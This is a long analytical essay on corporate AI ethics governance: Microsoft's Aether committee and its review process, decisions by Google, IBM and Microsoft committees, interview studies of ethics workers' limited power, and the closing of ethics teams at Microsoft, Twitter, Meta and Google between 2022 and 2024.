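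The 2019 petition against James had succeeded in three days. It had about ten times as many signatures, but its signatories also asked for much less, since Google could satisfy them by giving up a council it hardly needed.

Resigning puts little pressure on a company that would be happy to see the board go. DeepMind Health's reviewers could have resigned in protest when Streams moved to Google, and because they were free to talk to journalists, their protest would have received some coverage. But the company was already ending the panel, so it would have faced only a few days of bad publicity. Acquisti's departure from Google's council also put little pressure on the company, because he left alone, before the council had met, and Google could have filled his seat.

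## Staff committees at Microsoft, Google and IBM and what they stopped, 2016–2021

Outside experts had little to lose by leaving a company, but they usually learned of its plans only when it chose to tell them. In the same years, Microsoft, Google and IBM formed review committees of their own employees, who were closer to the products and contracts but depended on the company for their pay. Microsoft set up its committee in 2017 and the other two followed in 2018, according to a Reuters report, carried by Euronews, on what the committees had stopped.

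### Who sat on Aether

Microsoft named its committee Aether, originally short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Accounts differ on when it began. *Aether Committee*, a history on the website of its chair, Eric Horvitz, gives 2016 and names the founders as Horvitz, a director of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft has also given 2017, as has MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* The history treats 2017 as the committee's first year, so the founders probably agreed on the idea in 2016 and the members started work some months later.

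The members were senior people. Nadella, in *Satya Nadella email to employees*, a message from Microsoft's chief executive in March 2018, described them as leaders from across the company. Jessica Cussins Newman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the committee two years later, partly by interviewing Horvitz. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, a digest of her study, gives it about 23 members from Microsoft's major departments and seven working groups. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, also from 2020, names only six groups, but doesn't present the list as complete:

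- sensitive uses of AI
- bias and fairness
- explaining what AI systems recommend and why
- reliability and safety
- interaction between people and AI
- good engineering practice

None of these accounts explains whether members volunteered or a manager nominated or assigned them, and none gives their hours. Nadella's wording suggests that Smith and his colleagues picked them. The members almost certainly had other jobs, as Horvitz and Smith did. Microsoft didn't create a full-time post in AI ethics until 2018, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, so people who also ran a department or a research group probably did the work for the first year or so.

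Microsoft introduced local reviewers called Responsible AI Champs in 2020. According to Microsoft training material, their own leadership teams nominate them, and they do the work in addition to a full-time role. Being nominated means they are not quite volunteers, but like volunteers they have to fit reviews around another job. Microsoft describes their task as informing decision-makers "instead of policing". A Champ who thinks a product is dangerous may have to say so to the leaders who nominated them and who want to ship it. But because Champs already work in the unit, they will hear about a risky project much earlier than a central committee would.

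Employees could also approach the committee directly through a service called Ask Aether. According to Wright, Aether sent senior management written reports on the concerns employees raised.

### How a sensitive case moved through Microsoft

Aether's working group on sensitive uses proposed a test in 2017 for deciding which projects needed special review. A project counts as sensitive if its use or misuse has a significant probability of causing any of the following:

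- serious physical or psychological injury to someone
- a consequential negative effect on a person's legal position or life opportunities, including access to credit, education, work, healthcare, housing or insurance
- a restriction of someone's human rights, such as privacy, free expression or peaceful assembly

These criteria refer to consequences, not to any particular technology, which helps explain why they have lasted. The working group wrote them when face recognition was a leading worry, and in 2026 Microsoft was applying almost the same three to AI agents.

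Microsoft's training unit *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, which offers the company's review process as a model for other organisations, describes the steps a case went through after 2019. By then Microsoft had created a central Office of Responsible AI, but Aether's working group still heard difficult cases.

1. An employee, who may be an engineer or a seller dealing with a customer, recognises that a project meets one of the criteria and reports it through a central tool.
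2. The tool sends the case to the local Champ. The Champ gathers the facts with the Office and the project team, assesses the effects on individuals and society, and looks for guidance from similar cases.
3. If earlier guidance doesn't settle the matter, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ presents it to the Sensitive Uses working group.
4. The group makes recommendations. It can pass a hard case to the full Aether committee, which advises the Senior Leadership Team, Microsoft's top executives.
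5. The Senior Leadership Team decides novel cases with a high impact. The Champ and the Office then advise the project team on what to change, or occasionally advise it to stop.

Review is formally compulsory. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, teams must notify the Office of any sensitive use. The weak point is that an employee must first recognise that a project qualifies, and a seller close to signing a contract has a reason to overlook this. Microsoft trains its staff to use the criteria and has since made a workflow tool mandatory for its responsible-AI assessments, according to *Responsible AI*, an account by its internal IT organisation. By 2026, employees releasing generative AI products answered a short set of factual questions, and software used the answers to determine which requirements applied.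 This leaves less room for self-serving judgement but still depends on employees answering truthfully.

The reviewers' power extended beyond the cases they met to discuss, because their advice could be reused. Once the working group had advised against something, a Champ could apply the same guidance to the next team that asked, without convening the group or involving an executive.

In the hardest cases, however, Aether could only advise. While it still ran the reviews, its summaries for the leadership often gave several options and the trade-offs of each, according to Horvitz's history. Offering several options probably led to better decisions than a single proposal would have, but it also left the executives better informed and so gave Aether less control over what they chose.

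### Police, prisons and the Pentagon

Microsoft's training unit describes how one case went through the whole process. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee reported all three uses, and the Champ took them to the working group.

The group decided Microsoft would not support the use of face recognition in the traffic stops. The technology was more likely to misidentify women and minorities, and a mistake at the roadside could lead to a wrongful arrest. The group thought neither the technology nor the institutions around it were ready. It supported a trial of the two prison uses, on condition that staff were trained and kept control of the system, and that the customer came back to Microsoft before extending it to other uses.

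This example is useful because the reviewers split up the request, which a simple yes or no would not have allowed. It is weaker as evidence of a veto, because the agency decided not to pursue the traffic stops after Microsoft explained its concerns. The case does not show what would have happened if the agency had insisted or threatened to take the entire contract elsewhere.

Aether's influence over Microsoft's work for a much larger customer, the US Defense Department, is harder to judge. In 2019 Microsoft won a contract worth up to $10 billion to rebuild the department's cloud computing. Critics asked what the committee was for if it could not prevent that. Microsoft answered that its AI principles did not rule out military work if the systems were safe, reliable and accountable. Aether never published an objection, but according to Wright it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive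 retreat that year. VentureBeat, also reporting on Newman's study, credits the committee with helping to write Microsoft's internal policy on defence contracts. Aether seems to have had some say over the terms of military work, but there is no sign that it could have stopped the contract or that most of its members wanted to.

### "Significant sales have been cut off"

Horvitz, Aether's chair, said in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University on 9 April 2018 that "this committee has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off", GeekWire reported. He added that Microsoft had written limits into the terms of other sales, such as a ban on using its pattern-recognition software for face recognition.

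Horvitz did not name a customer or an application, or give the number or value of the lost sales. When GeekWire asked about them, Microsoft gave no details about sales and replied with a general statement that it had created Aether to "identify, study and recommend" policies and practices. Those verbs describe an advisory body more than one with real authority.

CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that Microsoft had "systematically terminated" sales to potential customers who violated its human rights commitments. In a later clarification, CIO Dive said that it had updated the article to reflect Horvitz's comments on Microsoft's stance and that the company had supplied a statement, which was the same general one. The clarification did not withdraw the claim, which the updated article still attributes to Horvitz alone.

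Horvitz was well placed to know, and a senior employee would be taking a risk by inventing lost sales in public. He also had an interest in presenting his committee as effective. "Significant" could refer to large sums or to important principles, and "cut off" could mean anything from cancelling a contract to declining to bid. His claim is good evidence that Microsoft turned down some business after Aether's advice, though it gives little indication of how much.

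Later statements have the same gap. In 2023 Microsoft again claimed that it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. In his history, Horvitz also credits the reviews with leading the company to decline some customer engagements and limit others, but he doesn't say how many.

### The Office of Responsible AI takes over

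In 2019 Microsoft moved the running of these reviews from Aether to the new Office of Responsible AI, which Aether had helped to form. Natasha Crampton, Aether's former chief counsel, became head of the Office. The Office writes the company-wide rules, helps teams and customers follow them, manages the sensitive cases and works on public policy. Its main rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, turns Microsoft's principles into specific tasks for the people who build a product.

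The new arrangement took time to have any effect. IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* found most of Microsoft's AI policies still in a pilot phase, and Crampton told the site that the company had been trying out the Standard for almost five months.

The handover supplied staff with time to do the reviews, something a committee of busy executives and scientists could not easily provide. In 2023 Crampton wrote for Microsoft that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. These figures cover the whole company, and the Office itself was presumably much smaller. In the same post she defended the decision to wind down what was left of a separate Ethics & Society team.

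Aether kept its advisory role and turned to newer problems. It organises "Laser" studies, in which experts from several Microsoft teams spend weeks or months on one emerging technology and report to senior leaders. They studied early versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and of GPT-4, the OpenAI model whose releases a joint Deployment Safety Board was meant to review. The experts gave the product teams guidance months before general release and recommended further research and safeguards, but it is not known whether they ever recommended against a release. A 2019 project on tracing the origin of images and video had a more visible result, an industry standard for labelling AI-generated media.

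This seems a sensible use of people who have other jobs, because a research question, unlike many customer contracts, can wait a few weeks while its experts are busy.

By 2025 the Office had a full-time Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team, whose members had backgrounds ranging from cybersecurity to law. A Sensitive Uses Panel of specialists from Microsoft's research, policy and engineering groups advised on difficult social and technical questions, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The report lists Aether in the wider community around the Office, along with Microsoft Research and the AI Red Team, which attacks products to find their flaws. Microsoft's public web page on responsible AI still named the Office and Aether in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Office of Responsible AI and AETHER Committee*.

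The reviews appear to have gained more formal authority. They now end in "requirements", and the report describes a product team adding safeguards to meet them. The company does not explain who can waive a requirement. In the older process, the Senior Leadership Team had the final say on the most sensitive matters, and nothing suggests this has changed.

Each division now has a corporate vice-president who answers for responsible AI, a division lead who runs the day-to-day work, and Champs below them. The vice-presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council that meets every quarter. Smith leads it with the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The Office's leaders also report to a committee of the board of directors, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

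This is fairly close to mandated staffing, because company policy assigns the work to a named executive in every division rather than relying on volunteers. But Microsoft wrote that policy and can change it. The vice-presidents also represent engineering and sales, so some of them must be judging products their own divisions want to sell. EU law treats a similar overlap as a possible conflict of interests for a data protection officer. Microsoft could reply that a vice-president can change a product's design, which an independent officer with no engineers could not.

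### Four decisions at three companies

The fullest public account of the committees' decisions comes from interviews Reuters conducted in 2021 with the people in charge of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM. The interviews covered four main cases.

| Body | Members | Decision | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's "Lemonaid" committee | About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | Rejected a credit-scoring project in October 2020 | Unknown, presumably the heads of Google Cloud or Google |
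| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council | More than a dozen top executives and engineers | Held back new emotion-reading services in 2020 | Unknown, presumably the chief executive |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel | Specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering | Approved voice copying, with limits, for full release in February 2021 | The Senior Leadership Team |
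| IBM's AI Ethics Board | About 20 department leaders | Declined a face-recognition request early in the pandemic | Unknown, presumably the chief executive |

Reuters called these decisions vetoes, but in three of the four cases neither Reuters nor the companies identified anyone who could have reversed the decision. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether a committee could bind its company or only gave advice that the company took.

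### Credit scores and emotions at Google

Google Cloud had two committees, called Iced Tea and Lemonaid. Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'*, reported that Iced Tea examined general-purpose tools that many customers might use, while Lemonaid examined systems that a particular customer wanted Google to build. Tracy Pizzo Frey, the unit's managing director for responsible AI, sat on both, presumably as part of her job. It is unknown how the other members got their seats or whether they had time for the work.

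The credit-scoring request reached Google Cloud in September 2020 from a financial firm that thought AI could judge borrowers better than existing methods. Google Cloud already had several large banks as clients, and it wanted a foothold in AI credit scoring, which it expected to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. After weeks of discussion, Lemonaid's members concluded that the system would have to learn from past lending and could therefore repeat old discrimination against people of colour and other groups.

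The committee then adopted a policy of skipping every deal related to creditworthiness until Google could resolve these concerns. This is the best evidence that any of the staff committees had real authority, because the policy kept a sales team out of a promising market and applied to future customers too.

There are two reasons for caution about this case. First, the committee told the sales team that Google Cloud aimed to develop credit-related applications someday, once research on unfair bias had caught up. Google therefore gave up one contract and an early start, but could still enter the market later. Second, the vote was unanimous, and managers were among the voters. If they agreed with the social scientists, the case doesn't show what would have happened had the business side badly wanted the deal. A cautious executive might have refused the project without any committee, because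 a bank accused of racist lending can expect lawsuits and bad publicity, and so can its supplier.

Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google Cloud, gave Kahn two more examples. One customer wanted software to monitor calls to its support centres and estimate callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice. Google avoided it because of the danger of racial or ethnic bias. Google was also wary of a tool for checking whether factory workers were wearing their safety equipment, because employers might use it to obstruct a union and a repressive government could adapt it to track dissidents. Moore did not give the value of either project.

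Unlike the two Cloud committees, the Advanced Technology Review Council covered all of Google. Its members decided that software should not infer emotions from faces, partly because people in different cultures express feelings differently. Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation team, explained the reasoning to Reuters. Google later split up her team.

The ruling applied to new services. In 2021, Iced Tea was still reviewing a tool Google had released in 2015 that sorted photographs of people by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The council's members seem to have done the easier part first, since holding back an unreleased feature disappoints a product team, but withdrawing a six-year-old one may break paying customers' software.

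The council also probably doesn't belong in the same category as the others. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a panel of top executives is mostly the boss. Its decisions are likely to be followed because its members already have the authority to make them without an ethics council. The council can therefore stop projects its members oppose, but it is no check on those they want to launch.

### Copied voices and masked faces

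Of the four cases, only Microsoft's ended in approval. Its Custom Neural Voice software can reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. This could restore speech to people who have lost it, but it could also be used to fake statements by politicians. The Sensitive Uses panel debated the product for more than two years and consulted Smith. It then allowed full release on conditions, including a check that the person whose voice would be copied had agreed. A team that included Responsible AI Champs also had to approve each purchase.

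In this case, Champs helped make decisions as well as inform them, since a customer could not buy the product without the approval of a team that included Champs. This kind of power over individual sales may matter more in practice than the original decision to release the product, because the people who hold it use it every week.

Microsoft gave up two years of unrestricted sales and, after that, sales to customers who could not meet the conditions. The delay suggests that a product could not go on general sale while the panel was undecided. It may also mean that the product was not urgent. If voice copying had been central to Microsoft's plans in 2019, Smith and his colleagues could have settled the argument far sooner. Consistent with this, Copilot Voice, a speaking version of Microsoft's main AI assistant, went through a Sensitive Uses review in time for the assistant's relaunch in October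 2024, only five months after OpenAI released the model behind it, GPT-4o.

IBM's board grew out of an informal effort. When Francesca Rossi joined the company in 2015 to work on AI ethics, she brought together 40 colleagues to explore the subject. They published a paper committing IBM to creating an internal ethics board. According to *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021), Rossi and the chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, led the board. Employees known as "focal points" had official roles helping their business units with ethical questions. Volunteers belonged to a separate "advocacy network" meant to promote an ethical culture.

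IBM did not involve its volunteers in review decisions, whereas Microsoft had employees with other jobs make the first assessment of a case. IBM's arrangement makes it clearer who is responsible, but it may be a drawback that volunteers have no regular way to turn a concern about a product into a decision on it.

The request that IBM declined came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a client wanted a customised face-recognition system that could spot fevers and face coverings. The board concluded that people could do these checks well enough by hand, with less intrusion on privacy, since nobody would keep photographs for a database. Six months later, IBM announced that it was discontinuing its face-recognition service. The refusal may have contributed to that decision, but IBM may already have been losing interest in the technology, in which case the board turned down a sale that the company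 did not much want.

None of the four decisions took an established, profitable product off the market. This fits the prediction that advisers have the most influence when the least is at stake, but four cases are too few to test it, especially since the companies picked them.

### Refusals without a rate

All four examples came from people whose job was to run the ethics programmes, which gave them more reason to describe refusals than occasions when an executive ignored them. The companies also controlled which refusals became public, and none of them told Reuters how many projects its committee had reviewed or what share it had turned down. Rights activists complained more broadly that such committees can't be truly independent and that competition limits what they publish. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that a fully transparent and independent committee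 might be better than any other solution, but he did not think it realistic.

Microsoft has since reported that its Sensitive Uses team processed more than 1,900 submissions between 2019 and June 2026. More than 450 came in the final year, roughly twice the average for earlier years. Over 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% were projects built for particular customers. Separately, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features that year.

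Microsoft does not report how many of the 1,900 cases it declined. Its disclosures are compatible with 20 refusals, a rate of about 1%, or with 200, a rate of nearly 11%.

Even a published refusal rate would be hard to interpret. A low rate might mean that the reviewers approve almost anything, or that sellers have learned not to submit projects likely to be refused. The rate might also leave out customers who withdraw after hearing the reviewers' concerns, as the police agency did. A company could publish more useful figures without naming its customers: how often the reviewers objected to a project that its business unit still wanted, who won, and how much money was involved.

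The team receives 450 submissions a year, or almost two every working day. The Responsible AI Council meets four times a year, so its members cannot study more than a small fraction of them. The Office's staff must in effect decide most routine cases, and they probably have a good deal of real authority over them.

Most of the cases that Microsoft describes in detail end with a changed product. Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiologist's report, stays off until the radiologist turns it on, and nothing enters the patient's record without the radiologist's approval. The Copilot Voice team added a check that blocks the assistant if its voice strays too far from the ones on offer, so that it can't imitate a real person. Copilot Cowork, an AI agent, needs the user's permission before it sends emails or arranges meetings. Changes like these may well prevent more harm than an occasional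 refusal, because many people use these products.

A product team can also accept these changes without giving up its launch. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork to early users in late March 2026 and put it on general sale in June. It has not said whether any reviewer asked for more time.

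## Why ethics teams lacked power and were cut, 2020–2024

Microsoft required sensitive projects to go to its reviewers. Many AI ethics workers at technology companies in the early 2020s had no such rule, so they had to find the risky projects themselves and then persuade product teams to change them. Between October 2022 and January 2024, Microsoft, Twitter, Meta and Google each closed or broke up a team that worked on AI ethics. Two interview studies from about the same time help explain why the companies could do this so easily.

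### Two interview studies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The companies ranged in size from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The results could be biased in either direction, because frustrated employees may have been keener to talk, while those in the worst disputes may have signed agreements that kept them quiet.

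Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people from eight companies in the United States between February and July 2023 for *Minimum Viable Ethics*. Twenty-one were full-time employees and five were contractors or volunteers. The study included people who had left ethics work in the previous three years, because interviewing only current employees would have missed anyone who had lost their job. It excluded lawyers and policy staff, who settled some of the arguments, according to the interviewees.

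Both studies rely on what ethics workers remembered and chose to tell, and product managers might have described the same disputes differently. The two sets of interviews agree closely, but some people may have taken part in both. Most of Ali and colleagues' interviewees found product teams agreeable, and several were pleasantly surprised by how well they were received, but they struggled because nobody had to act on what they said.

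### How advice lost its force

Consulting the ethics team was usually optional. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said small teams could not keep auditing every product, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms. Some managers did not know of a team to consult. The researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company, though this is a tiny sample.

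Product teams that did ask for advice often asked after they had trained the model and were about to release it. By then the most useful remedies, such as collecting better data or leaving AI out of the feature, would have meant missing the launch date. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that they concentrated on changes a team could still make at the end and spent less time recommending bigger ones. Aghion and Tirole's warning about self-censorship applies here. The company's records would show a product team accepting advice, but not the better advice that nobody gave. Late fixes could also cause problems, as when one company introduced a blocklist before public demonstrations of some important products and broke its other systems.

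The people who decided what to fix had strong reasons not to delay launches. Executives set launch dates with investors in mind, and product managers had two weeks to three months to meet targets for things like revenue and monthly users. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had been an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm. He never saw strong enough evidence, and without it the company carried on as before. An ethics team in this position has a harder case to make than a product team with a sales forecast, because it has to prove a harm that hasn't happened yet.

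This left the ethics workers dependent on goodwill. One would find out who on a product team had the most influence, so that he could have the right people in the room when he presented his results. Another described having to ask engineers for help without asking too often. They spent more time with teams that cared about the subject and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, although the products of indifferent teams may well need more attention. Frequent reorganisations made this worse. The intern had three bosses in three months, and an ethics worker whose only influence came from personal contacts could lose it whenever those contacts moved.

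A hypothetical example shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose half of a company's risky projects reach the ethics team, half of those arrive early enough to fix properly, and product managers accept half of the proposals that would delay their work. The team then fixes one risky project in eight. Requiring a review of every risky project raises this to one in four, and also requiring that the review happen at the design stage raises it to one in two. Whether the rest are fixed depends on whether product managers can still reject the team's proposals.

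A few companies had made review compulsory. A small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described a process much like Microsoft's, in which every project had to undergo an assessment at the start and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had introduced optional reviews, urged teams to use them, and later won leaders' support for requiring them. At companies with established procedures, named people approved each stage of a release. Senior leaders sometimes read the documents closely enough to spot results that a product team might have cherry-picked.

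But compulsory review did not necessarily give reviewers a say in the outcome. At a company with well-defined release procedures, an applied scientist who had to look for problems in a major product was told that it would ship in three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain inputs and outputs of a generative AI product. The product team accepted the advice for other parts of the system but kept the disputed feature because it expected that feature to sell.

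In general, ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measurement required little from the product team, though some teams still made it difficult. One team did not give the ethics staff access to a version of the system matching what customers would use, so the staff had to write programs to collect the system's outputs. Many interviewees did not know how product teams reached their final decisions.

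Some ethics workers did not want a veto or the final decision. They saw their job as supplying accurate information, and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. Perhaps they had got used to having little power, but their view is also reasonable, since an ethics specialist may know little about a product's benefits.

### Who carried the risk

Without a procedure for delaying a launch, an employee has to argue for it personally. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had started his company's AI ethics work and left because he expected to become its whistleblower. He would be the one to see any problem that emerged just before or after a launch, and he had no protection. He added that people in his position were often too junior to tell a team to abandon its product.

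Spending time looking for problems could also damage a career, because companies judged employees on launches and targets. Earlier interviews by Rakova and colleagues had found the same risk for volunteers, so a paid post in AI ethics did not remove it. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and people of colour, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up. The study is too small to measure that difference.

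### What the successful arguments left out

Ethics workers learned to ask for things that product teams already had reasons to want. One told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered instead to help make a better product. Ahlawat and colleagues found that legal arguments were the most effective. One interviewee said that a single lawyer citing a regulatory requirement would override any amount of disagreement among executives.

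The study's title refers to the "minimum viable product", a start-up term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. The researchers concluded that ethics workers were achieving something similar. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a change carried no legal risk in the near future and would clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get it done.

Ethics workers chose proposals that also served the company, which raised what Aghion and Tirole call *α*, the degree to which a subordinate's preferred project also benefits the superior. They won more arguments as a result, but counting those wins would overstate their power, because the company had the least reason to resist those proposals.

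The arguments teams chose also changed the work they did. One team had been helping users understand a system's behavior before its managers moved it to legal compliance. An engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team was unwilling because such content made up so little of the platform. Companies could also reduce their own risk in ways that harmed people. For example, a chatbot or image generator that refuses any request mentioning a particular minority will produce fewer offensive results but may also leave that minority out altogether.

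Compliance work was still useful, and some companies had whole teams for reducing discrimination in who saw which advertisements or for documenting models as legislation required. Ethics teams also gained influence during elections, public unrest and scandals, when executives worried more about risks. Occasionally, they turned an emergency fix into a permanent project. But a team that is most influential during a crisis will often gain that influence only after the harm has started.

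### What later studies confirmed and corrected

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people working in industry. More than 120 mentioned that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This is good evidence that the complaint was common, but it doesn't show much about how serious the problem was, and researchers who ask about obstacles are likely to hear about some. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, so they are less likely to have exaggerated the industry's failings.

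The review also found improvement. Studies published since 2023 describe specialist jobs, regular fairness tests and, in some cases, documentation work that counts towards an employee's performance targets. In one study, 26 people interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Ali and colleagues' description of informal persuasion was therefore already becoming dated when they published it.

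The work became more professional while several large companies were closing their best-known ethics teams. Both could happen because a company can employ more specialists and still give them little authority. The review found that teams remained short of staff and time. Committees modelled on the boards that approve medical research were rare, and those that existed often had no clear authority. Deng and colleagues warn that new roles and procedures may satisfy a regulator without changing what a company releases.

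These findings are less certain to apply to companies building the most capable models. Most of the 161 studies concerned older kinds of machine learning, and the reviewers call for more research inside labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Organization Matters* by Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), a study of generative AI, did find similar resistance within organisations. It drew on 17 interviews in China about red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), but only six interviewees worked in-house at technology companies, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

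### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team had the kind of job the interviewees described. It helped designers and engineers apply the Office of Responsible AI's rules. A former employee said people would read the Office's principles and not know what to do with them. The team made a role-playing game to help designers imagine how a product might cause harm. In 2022 it turned to the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products.

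The team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, explained the decision. He said the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, and that much of the team would therefore move elsewhere in the company.

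One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, because the team worried about the harm Microsoft had done to society. He refused, saying that the pressures had not changed and that employees did not have his view of them. When staff asked about the team's future, he said it was "evolving" and that product teams would do more of the work. On 6 March 2023, about five months later, the remaining members learned on a video call with him that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

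The recording is unusually good evidence because Montgomery was talking to his own staff, not the press. But he was explaining the October reorganisation, and the reasons for the final closure may have been different. He may also have found it convenient to blame his superiors for an unpopular decision. Even so, he did not say that the team's work was poor or that another group was already doing it.

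### The image-generator memo

A 2022 memo shows the team trying to influence Microsoft's launch of Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. The team found that a request containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. It warned that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand. This presented harm to other people as a risk to the company, a tactic that would have been familiar to the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed.

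The team proposed that Microsoft stop users from entering the names of living artists. It also suggested a marketplace that would offer an artist's work for sale when someone searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries in October, the same month it cut the team to seven. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible-AI staff.

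Both accounts may be true, since Microsoft could have made smaller changes than the ones the team wanted. Blocking artists' names would have made the product less appealing, and a marketplace would have taken time to build. But blocking names was feasible. OpenAI designed DALL-E 3, released in 2023, to decline requests for images in the style of a living artist.

### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI over the previous six years. This is almost certainly true, but it is a weak answer because Microsoft had no full-time post in AI ethics six years earlier. The number could have risen greatly since then and still have fallen in 2022.

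Crampton, the Office's head, gave a fuller defence in May 2023. She wrote that Microsoft had invested in the team selling OpenAI's models through its cloud service and had moved former ethics and society staff into user research and design teams. She said the company had learned from experience that this was a better way to get responsible-AI practices adopted. She counted 129 full-time staff on this work across the company, which suggests that Microsoft had not abandoned it, but she gave no earlier figure for comparison.

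Saving money was probably not the main reason for the October cut, since most of the staff stayed on Microsoft's payroll. The final closure also saved little, about $3.5 million a year even if each of the last seven people cost $500,000. Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, more than 500 times that saving. A delay to the new Bing could have cost far more than the team's salaries, which fits Montgomery's emphasis on speed.

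### Google's ethical AI researchers

Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI research team with Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020, managers asked her to withdraw a research paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying at the company. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff the paper ignored relevant research and did not meet the company's standard for publication.

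In February 2021 Google put its responsible-AI teams under a single leader, as Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*. The next day it fired Mitchell, who had used an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, according to Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021). Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reported that Samy Bengio, a research manager whom team members regarded as an important ally, resigned on 6 April.

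Unlike Microsoft, Google did not close the group. The researchers were not a review committee and had no power over products, but a published paper could influence customers and regulators, and Google had a procedure for approving papers before publication. Control over publication therefore mattered more in this dispute than control over launches. The dispute also had a lasting effect on people elsewhere, and many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Gebru as evidence of the risks in their own jobs.

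### Twitter, Meta and Google's reviewers

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team had some influence over the product before Elon Musk bought the company. In 2021 it published a study showing that the software Twitter used to crop photographs favoured white people over Black people and women over men, and Twitter largely stopped using the software. Musk took over in October 2022 and a week later laid off about half the company's employees, including the ethics team. He said he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day.

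Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to its AI infrastructure group. The company said this would bring them closer to product development and that it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI.

Google's Responsible Innovation team was closer to a review committee than the others. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018 to apply the company's AI principles, and its members included experts in ethics, human rights and user research, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. OODA Loop, summarizing a Wired article, reported that the team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard. The team had about 30 staff, so this was roughly 17 reviews per person.

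In January 2024 Gennai suddenly left her role. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that Google moved 90% of that team's staff to trust and safety, which mainly fought abuse of Google's services. Google's AI principles specialist, Sara Tangdall, also left that month for Salesforce. According to BTW Media, a Google spokesperson said the change would strengthen responsible innovation and extend it across the company, but would not explain how Google would manage the reviews in future. There were no reports of layoffs.

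### Which teams lasted

Microsoft could close the ethics and society team without delaying any launches, because no product needed its approval. The same seems to be true of the teams at Twitter and Meta, whose influence came from research, tools and advice. Closing such a team may lead to bad products or bad publicity later, but it doesn't delay the next release. The same weakness let Silicon Valley Bank carry on without a chief risk officer.

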